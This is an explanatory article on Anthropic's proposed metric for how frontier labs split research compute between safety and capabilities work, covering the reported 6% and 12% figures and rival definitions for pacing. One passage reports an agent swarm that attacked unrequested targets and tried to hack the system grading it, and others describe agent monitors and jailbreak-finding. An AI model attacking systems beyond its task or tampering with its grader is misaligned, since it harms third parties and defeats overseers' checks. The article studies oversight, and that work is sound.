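# Anthropic's proposed metric for compute spent developing and securing frontier models

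## What Anthropic proposed to measure, and why compute

Compute allocation measures how an artificial intelligence (AI) developer divides its computing resources among different uses. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, proposed it on 17 September 2026 as one of three measurements that AI developers could take of their own work and publish. From it the public can learn, among other things, a company's safety share, which is the percentage of its research computing that the company classifies as safety work.

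### Compute and how a lab spends it

In the AI industry, "compute" means the computing resources used to train, study and run AI systems. The industry usually measures it in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one specialised processor working for one hour. Because a new chip can do several times the work of an older one, analysts often convert a mix of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models of their day, run very large numbers of chips, and a chip can't do other work during the hours it spends on one job.

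Experiments use part of this compute. To find out whether a new training method works better, researchers typically train smaller models with and without it and compare the results. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, treats research ideas and the chips to test them as useless without each other.

The large training runs that produce the models come next. They begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and continue with reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning teaches the model to do things like solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant.

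A lab also runs models for its own staff, and this use has become more important as models have become able to do research work. Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* describes a company that delegates more and more of AI development to AI systems. A lab's AI research compute is the total it uses for experiments, training runs and internal use of models for research.

Serving compute is a separate category, used to run finished models for customers. Labs also run classifiers, which are models that scan customer traffic for signs of misuse, and some chips sit idle at any moment. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of the account a lab might publish. Its imaginary lab uses 64% of its compute for research that makes models more capable, 19% for serving customers and 4% for misuse classifiers, while 7% sits idle. These figures are not estimates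 of any real company's compute use.

Outsiders can see very little of how a lab actually divides its compute. A data centre is hard to hide because it is a large building with a large electricity supply, and a patient observer can make a fair guess at how many chips it holds. But the building looks the same whether the chips are training a new model, testing an old one for dangerous behaviour or answering customers' questions, and a lab can move chips from one job to another within a day. The evidence is in the lab's own records of which jobs ran where. Labs have a commercial reason to keep those records private, since a rival who knew how much compute a lab was putting into a line of research would know how promising the lab thought it was.

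Even when a lab gives outsiders access, they cannot always share what they find. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 studying how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR reviewed internal performance data, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason, especially for a company that wants the whole field to slow down, but the redactions leave readers dependent on METR's judgement. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief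 science officer, has himself remarked that labs rarely share data of this kind. He was writing about pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text.

### The argument over pacing

Anthropic made its proposal during a public argument about whether AI development was moving too fast. In late July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other frontier companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that society might need more time. They argued that competition puts any company or country that slows down alone at a disadvantage, and that nobody had the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier together. They asked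 the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

The request was only for the means to slow down, and it left open whether to use them. This may help explain why such senior people signed it, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and, from Anthropic, Kaplan, co-founder Jack Clark and chief executive Dario Amodei. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added a comment that he would like labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. Anthropic's measurements, seven weeks later, were roughly this sort of voluntary step.

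"Pacing" in this debate means deliberately delaying the development of AI systems of a given capability, by anything from a brief pause to a long-term limit on speed. Within about a week of the letter, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed several ways to do this, some of which would dictate how labs divide their compute.

Amodei went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay he published the weekend before Anthropic released its measurements. He argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, and he gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging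 Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A swarm of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers, had mounted cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack into the system that graded their performance. The damage was slight, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

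He conceded that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Current models, he thought, had so much to teach that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. He also insisted that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. His plan had three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its models and its training processes. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, without waiting for others.
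- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can, and take seriously the problem of verifying that everyone complies.

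Every step of the plan in Amodei's essay requires measurement. An embedded evaluator needs something definite to check, and companies that agree to limit their rate of progress have to agree on a quantity to limit. The measurements followed within days of the essay.

### The post of 17 September 2026

The Anthropic Institute, which Clark leads within the company, published Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It had also published the June post on AI systems that help to build AI. Anthropic explained its aim by writing that everyone should "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Better measurement and public reporting would let society decide what to do with the information. Anthropic also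 set out its methods so that other labs could take the same measurements.

One of the three measurements is the extent of AI-led research, meaning research in which an AI system takes the lead and makes consequential decisions, as graded on Anthropic's own scale. Anthropic put the figure at 26% of its AI research and development, and Campbell (2026) used that number in the headline *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

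Another is oversight of AI agents, meaning how well Anthropic can watch what agents do on its systems and interrupt them if necessary. This question has become harder to answer because an agent may now pass dozens of separate tasks to other agents.

Compute allocation is the remaining one, and for it Anthropic released figures on its own use in July 2026.

Anthropic cautioned that it would expect all of these numbers to change if labs coordinated on pacing. The snapshot therefore describes a company working under ordinary competition, not Anthropic's view of how a lab should divide its resources. Anthropic also planned to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Their work would include monitoring these metrics. At publication this was still a plan, and Anthropic's own reporting was the only basis for the figures.

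### Why compute

The metric's usefulness depends on Anthropic's reasons for including compute, so they are worth restating as claims that evidence could support or undermine.

It called compute a main input to AI progress, or in Wheatley's paraphrase the primary fuel that AI runs on. If this is right, a lab that gains research compute should advance faster, and one that loses it should slow down, when its staff and their ideas stay the same. Tadepalli uses a simple model of this relationship, which he takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

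software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

The two exponents add up to one, so a lab that doubles both inputs doubles its rate of progress. If it halves its research compute and keeps its labour constant, its rate falls to 0.5^0.45, or about 73%, of what it was. On these numbers, compute matters a great deal, but progress falls by a smaller proportion than compute does.

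The model probably understates the effect of a cut in compute today, because it treats labour and compute as separate. Once AI systems do much of the research, some of the labour itself runs on compute, so a lab that lost half its chips might lose some of its labour too. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) similarly argues that more compute means more AI researchers as well as more experiments running in parallel.

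The evidence from Anthropic itself is disputed. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. Lorica reports that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. This seems to weaken the claim that compute drives progress. Tadepalli replies that when researchers become more productive, a lab has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and that after allowing for this the share due to AI drops below half. Compute for experiments need not grow at the same rate as compute for training runs, so both findings could be true. But Tadepalli infers the increase in experimental compute from Anthropic's incentives. Regularly published figures for research compute would show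 whether it took place, which is a good argument for the metric whoever is right.

Anthropic also held that the division of compute shows where developers are concentrating their efforts, and how this changes over time. This is plausible because chip-hours given to one team are unavailable to others, so allocating them involves a trade-off that stating a priority does not. One could test the claim by comparing the compute figures with other signs of effort, such as how many researchers work on a subject and how they spend their time. If a lab moved a third of its researchers to safety work and safety's share of compute barely changed, that share would be a poor guide to effort.

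Some mismatch seems likely, since some kinds of research need more compute than others. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of research compute, 10 of them on safety, and then adds a training run that uses another 100. Its safety share falls from 10% to 5%, even though safety research still uses 10 units. The claim is more plausible for large changes within one lab than for small differences between labs.

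Finally, Anthropic wrote that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", and so could become an important lever in a future pacing effort. It is plausible that compute is easier to verify than other inputs, since chips are physical objects that draw power and sit in known buildings, while an inspector has no way to count the good ideas in a research team. The claim is less obvious when applied to what a lab used its compute for. An outsider could check the total chip-hours against purchase records and electricity bills, but the purpose of each job is harder to check because the lab itself writes the descriptions.

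A fair test would give independent auditors the same records and see whether they divided the compute the same way and noticed a deliberately mislabelled job. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, supports regular compute reports but wants third-party auditors to verify them, ideally with government backing. Verification between rival states is harder still. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, finds that the technical tools for verifying a treaty on AI training are not yet ready to deploy. Anthropic plans to invite its evaluators in and show them its data, so this finding does not refute its claim. It does mean that "most verifiable" describes what auditors could do with enough access, which readers of the September figures did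 not have.

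## Reading the figures Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic disclosed two compute percentages, both for a single week, 13 to 20 July 2026. About 6% of the company's AI research compute went to safety research. The other figure, about 12%, concerns research that AI systems carry out, but published accounts contradict each other on exactly what it measures.

The Chinese technology news site IT之家 published a detailed account, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), within a day of Anthropic's post. EconoTimes followed on 25 October with a much shorter one, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The two accounts agree on the week and the 6% figure, so that figure is the easier one to interpret.

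### The safety share of 6%

The 6% is a share of AI research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. Saying that Anthropic spends 6% of its total compute on safety research therefore overstates the share.

To find the share of all compute, a reader has to multiply by the fraction that goes to research:

safety research as a share of all compute = 0.06 × (research compute ÷ all compute)

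Safety research takes 3% of total compute if research takes half of it, and 4.2% if research takes 70%. The 50% and 70% are illustrations and do not come from Anthropic. Because of rounding, "about 6%" presumably covers 5.5% to 6.5%, so across these two cases safety research's share of total compute could be between roughly 2.8% and 4.6%.

The choice of denominator can change the impression a lab gives without changing what it does. Larsen and Dean describe an imaginary lab that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 4% for other research, which they treat as safety research. Research is then 68% of the total, and the safety share of research is 4 ÷ 68, or 5.9%, almost exactly Anthropic's figure. The lab could also truthfully publish 4%, the safety share of all its compute. Or it could count its misuse classifiers, which use another 4%, as safety, add them to both halves of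 the fraction, and publish 8 ÷ 72, or 11%. A reader who saw these three numbers from three companies would probably rank the companies, even though they all used their compute the same way.

Anthropic left out its own safety classifiers and did not count work that advances both safety and capabilities as safety work. IT之家 reports that the company called its percentages conservative for these two reasons. Both choices do lower the safety share, but neither news report gives the amount of compute involved, so readers can't tell by how much. If dual-purpose work used 1% of research chip-hours, counting it as safety would raise the share from 6% to 7%. If it used 10%, the share would be 16%.

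"Conservative" is also Anthropic's own description of the 6% figure. The figure is a lower bound only if everything counted in it is safety research, and an independent auditor might exclude some of it. For instance, a tool built to find hidden faults in a model might also help train the next one.

Anthropic cautioned that the share does not directly represent how much work it puts into safety, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. For example, researchers who spend a month reading a model's transcripts for signs of deception may use very little compute. This caveat limits Anthropic's claim that the division of compute shows where developers concentrate their efforts.

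The news reports give the rules for what counted, but much less detail about how Anthropic applied them. According to IT之家, Anthropic measured AI-led research by drawing about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouping them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level of automation. Neither IT之家 nor EconoTimes describes a comparable procedure for compute. Anthropic might have sorted its chip-hours by team, by project or by individual job, and these methods could give different results. Sorting by team would count all of a safety team's jobs as safety research and miss a safety experiment run by the pretraining team.

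### Two readings of the 12%

IT之家 presents the 12% as a second safety share. On this reading, about 12% of the compute used for the AI research that AI systems carry out went to safety. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for users of the machine-learning software PyTorch, gives the same interpretation.

EconoTimes takes the 12% to mean that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of all Anthropic's AI research compute. On this reading, the number has nothing to do with safety.

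The two readings have quite different implications. Suppose, for example, that Anthropic used 1,000 chip-hours of research compute in the week, of which 60 went to safety.

| | EconoTimes' reading | IT之家's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What the 12% is a share of | All research compute | AI-driven research compute |
| Chip-hours of AI-driven research | 120 | Unknown, but at most about 500 |
| Safety chip-hours within AI-driven research | Unknown, from 0 to 60 | 12% of the AI-driven chip-hours |
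| AI-driven research as a share of all compute, if research takes 50% or 70% | 6% or 8.4% | Unknown |

The limit of 500 follows from the 6%. Safety research used only 60 chip-hours in total, and 60 is 12% of 500, so AI-driven research cannot have used more than 500. On IT之家's reading, AI-driven research therefore took no more than about half of research compute, and the share of it that went to safety was at least twice the share in other research. For example, if AI-driven research took 250 of the 1,000 chip-hours, 30 of those would be safety research. The other 30 hours of safety research would be spread over the remaining 750, a share of 4%.

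The two readings would also justify opposite reactions to a later change in the number. If the 12% rose to 24%, EconoTimes' reading would imply that AI systems were using twice as large a share of the resources for building their successors, which is close to what people worried about recursive self-improvement want to know. On IT之家's reading, the same rise would be mildly good news, because it would mean that AI-driven research had shifted towards safety.

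There is some evidence for each reading. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed two ways of managing compute, reserving some of it for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents. To do the first, a company would need to know its safety share, and to do the second, it would need to know how much compute its agents were using. If EconoTimes is right, those are the two figures Anthropic published. The other reading is supported by two summaries in different languages that gave it within about a day, and IT之家's is much the more detailed report. But both summaries were translating an English text, and a phrase such as "AI-driven research" could easily have ended up attached to the wrong percentage.

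EconoTimes' reading looks slightly more likely because it gives each figure an obvious purpose, but this is an inference about what Anthropic would have wanted to measure. The question can be settled only by the wording of the compute section in Anthropic's post, which is also the best source for a definition when quoting the 12%.

Even if EconoTimes is right, the number is also ambiguous because an AI agent uses compute both by running and by launching experiments. Suppose an agent runs for 1 chip-hour and in that time starts an experiment that takes 50. Anthropic would count 1 chip-hour of AI-driven research if it included only the agent, and 51 if it included the experiment too. Neither news report specifies which method Anthropic used.

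The 12% also differs from the 26% of research work that Anthropic graded as AI-led, because it is a share of compute in one week of July rather than a share of work as of August. AI systems could easily lead a quarter of the work while using an eighth of the compute, since a few large training runs can use many chip-hours. "AI-driven" in the compute figures may not mean the same as "AI-led" on Anthropic's scale.

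### What one week can represent

The measured period runs from a Monday to the following Monday, which is long enough to average out differences between day and night and between weekdays and the weekend. If Anthropic counted every job on its systems, the figures have no sampling error for that week. They would be enough to refute a claim that half of the company's research compute was going to pure safety research at the time.

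A week is much less useful for judging a year, because large training runs last longer than a week and do not run all the time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training. The safety share rises when a training run is paused and falls when one is added. If a lab used 100 units of research compute a week, 6 of them on safety, and paused a run that was using 40, its safety share would rise from 6% to 10% (6 ÷ 60). Interpreting Anthropic's 6% properly would require knowing whether a large run was under way between 13 and 20 July, which neither IT之家 nor EconoTimes reports.

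The week also fell in a period of rapid change. IT之家 puts AI-led research at less than 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. According to PyTorchKR's *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a Korean summary of METR's work at Anthropic, METR thought it possible that by 15 July, in the middle of the measured week, the company had already passed its early-warning threshold for a doubling of the pace of progress. That threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. METR agreed with Anthropic that the direct risk of catastrophe from its models at that time was low. If AI systems were taking over research this quickly, the division of compute may also have been changing, and the figures were already two months old when Anthropic published them.

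The July week is most useful as a baseline. If Anthropic repeated the measurement under the same rules and several weeks showed a rise from 6% to 12%, the change would be hard to dismiss as noise. A rise from 6% to 7% might only reflect when a training run finished.

### What the figures leave out

IT之家 reports that Anthropic regards all its measurements as prototypes, and that comparisons between labs still need common methods and independent verification. For compute, the two news reports also lack the more basic information listed below.

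A percentage doesn't show how much compute a lab devotes to safety unless the lab's total compute is also known. A lab that devotes 6% of a million H100-equivalents to safety uses 60,000 of them, which is more than the 40,000 used by a lab that devotes 20% of 200,000. Outside estimates of total compute can partly fill this gap, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how it produces them for Anthropic and four other developers.

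**The split between research and serving** is needed to convert 6% of research compute into a share of total compute. The regular disclosures that Lifland proposes could naturally include it, since his example classification has separate categories for AI research, safety research and running models for outside users. Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public, might also help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, noted in late October that the company had filed one. Such documents normally separate the cost of providing a service from the cost of research, but in dollars rather than chip-hours, so a reader would still have to estimate how much of each cost was compute.

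Security work, which protects a model from theft or a company's systems from intruders, is different from studying whether the model behaves safely. Anthropic may have put the compute for security under safety research, under other research or outside research altogether, so the 6% may not include it.

The figure for AI-led research was alarming because it came with a comparison from six months before. The 26% alone would not have shown how fast it was changing. Neither report gives such a comparison for the compute figures. The safety share might have been 3% or 12% in February, and each would suggest a very different direction for the company.

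**Error margins.** METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving shows why an error margin is useful. According to PyTorchKR, METR found that the annual gain on a combined benchmark index had risen from 15 points to 29, a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR added that it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3 or 3. These ranges show that the pace has probably increased, but that the size of the increase is uncertain. For compute, most of the error probably comes from classifying jobs rather than counting the compute they use. Anthropic could estimate the classification error by having two groups of staff sort the same jobs independently and publishing how far their totals differed.

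### Later figures from Anthropic and other labs

IT之家 reports that Anthropic hopes to keep publishing data of this kind. When EconoTimes covered the subject in late October, it still described the week in July. On 4 December, Kaplan released more internal data, showing Anthropic's pretraining loss over time, in response to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published the equivalent curve for OpenAI's models in November. Readers can use the two curves to compare, to some extent, what the companies' training has achieved, but not how much compute each company gives to safety.

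PyTorchKR reports that METR's contract included verifying compute allocation, but that Anthropic removed this from the scope partway through the assessment, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic published its measurements during that period. It may have had a good practical reason for the change, such as the time the check would take. But Anthropic had proposed that outside evaluators monitor these metrics, and it made its strongest claim about verifiability for compute. Without this check, the 6% is harder to rely on than it might have been.

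OpenAI published a related report on 6 September, eleven days before Anthropic's post. According to PyTorchKR's *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (2026), the report used internal logs and chip allocation records to show how far coding agents had sped up OpenAI's research. It included the value of the AI output each researcher used per day, how often agents succeeded at tasks lasting several hours, and how chip allocation changed when the company imposed safety measures. The last measure is the closest to Anthropic's metric, and in one respect it may be more informative, because it shows a change in response to a known event. But it is not the share of compute spent on safety, so readers cannot compare it with Anthropic's 6%.

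In August, Constantin reported OpenAI's estimate that its new safety monitoring added about 20% in compute overhead. That percentage is relative to the compute used for the monitored work, not the combined total. If OpenAI monitored all of its research, every 100 units of research compute would need another 20 for monitoring, which would be 20 ÷ 120, or about 17%, of the total. If it monitored only half, monitoring would add 10 units and make up about 9% of the total. In both cases, the figure covers monitoring models at work and excludes research into how to make them safe.

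Anthropic also monitors its own agents with a system that checks what an agent is about to do and can block it. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and that the system had blocked about one in 47,000 of them. Checking that many actions must use a fair amount of compute. Anthropic excluded "safety classifiers" from its 6%, but neither news report makes clear whether that term covers this system or only the ones that scan customers' traffic.

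## Deciding which compute counts as development and which as safety

A lab that runs a system to monitor its AI agents could count that system as a safety classifier, as safety research or as an ordinary part of running agents. The lab has to make many such decisions before it can publish a safety share, and they can change the result a great deal even if its use of compute stays the same.

Anthropic identifies the work that qualifies as safety and leaves everything else in the remainder of its AI research compute. Two outside proposals instead define the compute that makes AI more capable, in order to limit it. The shares from the two approaches don't add up to 100%, because some work, such as giving a chatbot a more pleasant voice, makes a model neither safer nor more capable. A lab that uses 90% of its research compute on capabilities does not necessarily use the other 10% on safety.

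### Anthropic's categories

Anthropic's post describes compute allocation as a measure of the resources behind developing more capable models. Anthropic counts safety research as part of AI research compute, whereas Lifland lists the two separately. A lab with 94 units of ordinary research and 6 of safety research therefore has 100 units of AI research compute by Anthropic's definition and 94 by Lifland's, which matters if someone proposes a cap on "AI R&D compute".

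IT之家 reported that the 6% excludes safety classifiers and dual-purpose work, so the test for inclusion is roughly whether research advances safety without also advancing capabilities. Anthropic could apply this test strictly or loosely. If it applied the test very strictly, hardly any research would count as safety, because almost any discovery about how models work might help somebody build a better one.

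### Security, misuse filters and agent monitoring

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists weight security among the measures that could block a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The list also includes sandboxing, which confines a model to a closed environment, and reviews of proposed code changes. Anthropic evidently regards weight security as part of its case that its models are safe. But a risk report groups measures by the danger they reduce, so the list doesn't show whether compute spent on weight security counts as development or safety. The rules that IT之家 reports do not mention weight security.

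The gap may not matter much for the figure, because encryption and access controls run mostly on ordinary servers and use few AI chips. But a lab could use a lot of compute if it set large numbers of AI agents to search its own software for weaknesses. That compute would be hard to classify as development or safety, because the search protects the weights but also gives the lab practice in building agents that are good at hacking.

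Misuse filters are easier to classify, at least when they are separate models. Anthropic excludes them from safety research, and Larsen and Dean put them in a separate category from both research and serving. Neither approach works well when the model serving the customer also does the filtering. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique of this kind that Anthropic has used since June. After Claude answers a customer, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude writes a brief assessment of whether the conversation involved a harmful request. This takes very little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation and only has to produce a few more words.

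Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger, separate classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It also found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. A compute report would probably count self-assessment as serving compute. Anthropic uses it in addition to its other classifiers, but if a lab used it to replace some of them, the lab's safety compute would fall even if its protection stayed the same or improved.

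An exclusion for "safety classifiers" could cover only the compute that runs them, or it could also cover the compute for training and attacking them. For example, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of Anthropic's former safety goals, lists a goal of finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic built an automated system to do this, compared it with the outsiders' attacks on its biological weapons classifiers, and declared the goal complete in October. This is safety research in any ordinary sense, but the narrower exclusion would not cover it.

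Monitoring a lab's own agents is potentially the largest of these items. IT之家 describes a system that reviews what agents have already done, in addition to the one that blocks dangerous actions. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of the highest-priority ones go to human reviewers. Anthropic reports on this work under its separate measurement of agent oversight, and the published rules for compute don't classify it as development or safety. Larsen and Dean's scheme would probably count it as safety, because they treat internal use of models as safety when it has no significant effect on capabilities.

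Monitoring AI agents is valuable, but the compute it takes grows with the activity it guards against, so a lab should report it on its own line instead of counting it as safety. Suppose monitoring adds 20% to the compute of the agents it watches, as OpenAI estimated for its own system. A lab has 100 units of research compute, of which 6 go to safety research and 20 to agents doing capabilities research. Monitoring those agents takes another 4 units, and counting it as safety gives a safety share of 10 ÷ 104, or 9.6%. If the lab then hands more of its capabilities research to agents, so that they use 60 of the 100 units, monitoring takes 12 units. The safety share rises by two thirds, to 18 ÷ 112, or 16%, although safety research still gets only 6 units.

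### Defining capabilities instead of safety

On 17 November 2026, two documents proposed definitions of capabilities compute. They are not fully independent, because Larsen co-wrote one and commented on drafts of the other.

Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, count compute as capabilities if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even when the work also improves safety. Their central examples are running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models internally to support any of these. They classify research compute as non-capabilities only if the research has "minimal" side effects on capabilities.

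A study that makes training 0.01% more efficient is capabilities research if "any" positive effect is enough, but not if "minimal" effects are acceptable. Larsen and Dean probably intend the softer version, because their imaginary lab still uses 4% of its compute for non-capabilities research. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact boundary is unimportant as long as a lab can't use its non-capabilities compute to greatly improve capabilities.

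Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, work out more carefully what such a definition has to achieve. They want one that governments could write into law or companies could adopt voluntarily, and they set three requirements:

- If a lab substantially cuts its compute for capabilities activities, AI progress should slow substantially.
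- This should remain true when companies change or redescribe their work to keep it out of the capabilities category.
- The definition should be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how it classifies an activity, even if they disagree about how much the activity really helps capabilities.

Lifland explains that the requirement about redescribed work is very important because a lab can evade almost any limit by persuading auditors to accept a false account of what its compute was for. A vague definition makes this easier because the lab can mislead them without lying outright.

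Westover and Sheffield tentatively reject counting everything an AI company does as capabilities, although they say this simple definition would meet all three requirements. Nobody could evade it by relabelling a job, and experts would have nothing to disagree about. But a narrower definition lets companies use the rest of their compute to improve safety. It also leaves room for outside access to models, which spreads both power and information about what the models can do.

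Westover and Sheffield's classification therefore begins with a broad capabilities category and exempts certain work from it, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If the boundaries prove too hard to judge, they suggest dropping one or both of these exemptions. Dropping the safety exemption would be drastic, because safety research would then count as capabilities, and a company under a compute limit would have to choose between safety research and capabilities work. The resulting disclosure would also not show what share of compute went to safety.

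In doubtful cases, Anthropic would much rather count harmless work as capabilities work than leave out work that speeds up AI development. It also regards activities that use very little compute as negligible, however they are classified. It doesn't claim that the resulting classification would accurately identify the work that ends up improving capabilities, because the boundaries are too fuzzy.

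Both rules work much better for limiting capabilities compute than for measuring the share of compute spent on safety. Suppose a lab uses 91 units on capabilities and 9 on safety, and a cautious auditor moves 3 doubtful units from safety to capabilities. The capabilities total rises from 91 to 94, an increase of about 3%, which would make little difference to a limit. The safety share falls from 9% to 6%, a drop of one third. The same problem affects work that uses little compute, because one unit is about 1% of the capabilities total but 11% of the safety total. A safety share taken from a classification designed for pacing is therefore likely to be too low, possibly by a large proportion.

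### Six hard cases

The definitions can be tested on an imaginary lab that uses 100 units of research compute in a week. Six units go to undisputed safety research, 70 to research that is plainly about capabilities, and 24 to five kinds of work that are hard to classify. The lab also uses separate compute to serve customers, and it will later train on the data from 3 units of that compute. These amounts are invented. Where a definition doesn't name a case, "probably" marks an inference from the definition's general rule.

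| Work | Units | Anthropic's rule, as reported | Larsen and Dean | Westover and Sheffield | Possible change in the 6% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | 8 | Probably not safety | Capabilities | Probably capabilities | 14% if the lab counts it as safety |
| Interpretability work that also speeds up training | 2 | Not safety | Capabilities | Probably capabilities | 8% if the lab counts it as safety |
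| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 3 | Probably safety | Probably not capabilities | Probably not capabilities | 9% if the lab counts them as safety |
| Training a frontier model for a safety experiment | 10 | Probably not safety | Capabilities | Probably capabilities | 16% if the lab counts it as safety |
| Agent sessions that mix both kinds of work | 1 | Unclear | Capabilities, unless the lab splits the session | Probably capabilities, unless the lab splits the session | 7% if the lab counts them as safety |
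| Serving compute whose data the lab later trains on | 3, outside the 100 | Unclear | Capabilities | Probably capabilities | 5.8% if the lab counts it as research |

The definitions mostly agree because they all exclude mixed work from the safety category. A more generous definition that counted all five disputed kinds of research as safety would put the lab's safety share at 30%, five times the share under the strict definitions.

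Training a model to do what people ask improves safety, because people can't control a model that ignores them. It also makes the model far more useful, including for writing its successor's code, so it counts as capabilities under Larsen and Dean's rule.

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes experiments about alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), theoretical work on what to aim for, and the direct work of making a particular system more aligned. Training Claude to follow instructions is direct work, so Anthropic's figure for safety research might omit it even if it had no effect on capabilities. To include it, Anthropic would have to decide how much of a single training run was for good behaviour and how much was for mathematics or coding.

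Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model as it works. Suppose a team looking for signs of deception also finds out why some training runs fail, which saves the lab a great deal of compute. Once that benefit is known, none of the three definitions treats the work as purely safety. But the benefit might appear months after the lab has published its figures, and a definition based on actual effects would then require the lab to revise them. It would be more practical to classify each project by the effects a well-informed reviewer would expect when it starts, and to accept some mistakes.

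**Dangerous-capability evaluations** measure whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Running a finished test doesn't improve the model, so it can reasonably count as safety. But to learn how dangerous a model could become, testers often have to bring out its best performance by giving it better tools or training it further on the task. If this produces a better hacking agent, capabilities have increased, whatever the testers' purpose. Westover and Sheffield's preference for false positives suggests that this preparatory work should count as capabilities even if the test itself does not.

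Many safety experiments are cheap, but a safety team can still need a large model because results from smaller ones may not transfer. In its June post, Anthropic described an experiment in which Claude-powered agents investigated whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in around a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

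Larsen and Dean list the training of more capable models as a central example of capabilities compute, whatever the reason for it. This seems right, because the model still exists after the experiment and the lab can sell it or use it for research. The experiment itself can count as safety. A lab that also counted the training run as safety could produce almost any figure it liked. If the run used 40 units instead of 10, counting it as safety would raise the safety share from 6% to 46%. The rule is less persuasive when researchers deliberately train a fault into an existing model to see whether they can detect the fault. That doesn't make the model more capable, so the retraining could reasonably count as safety.

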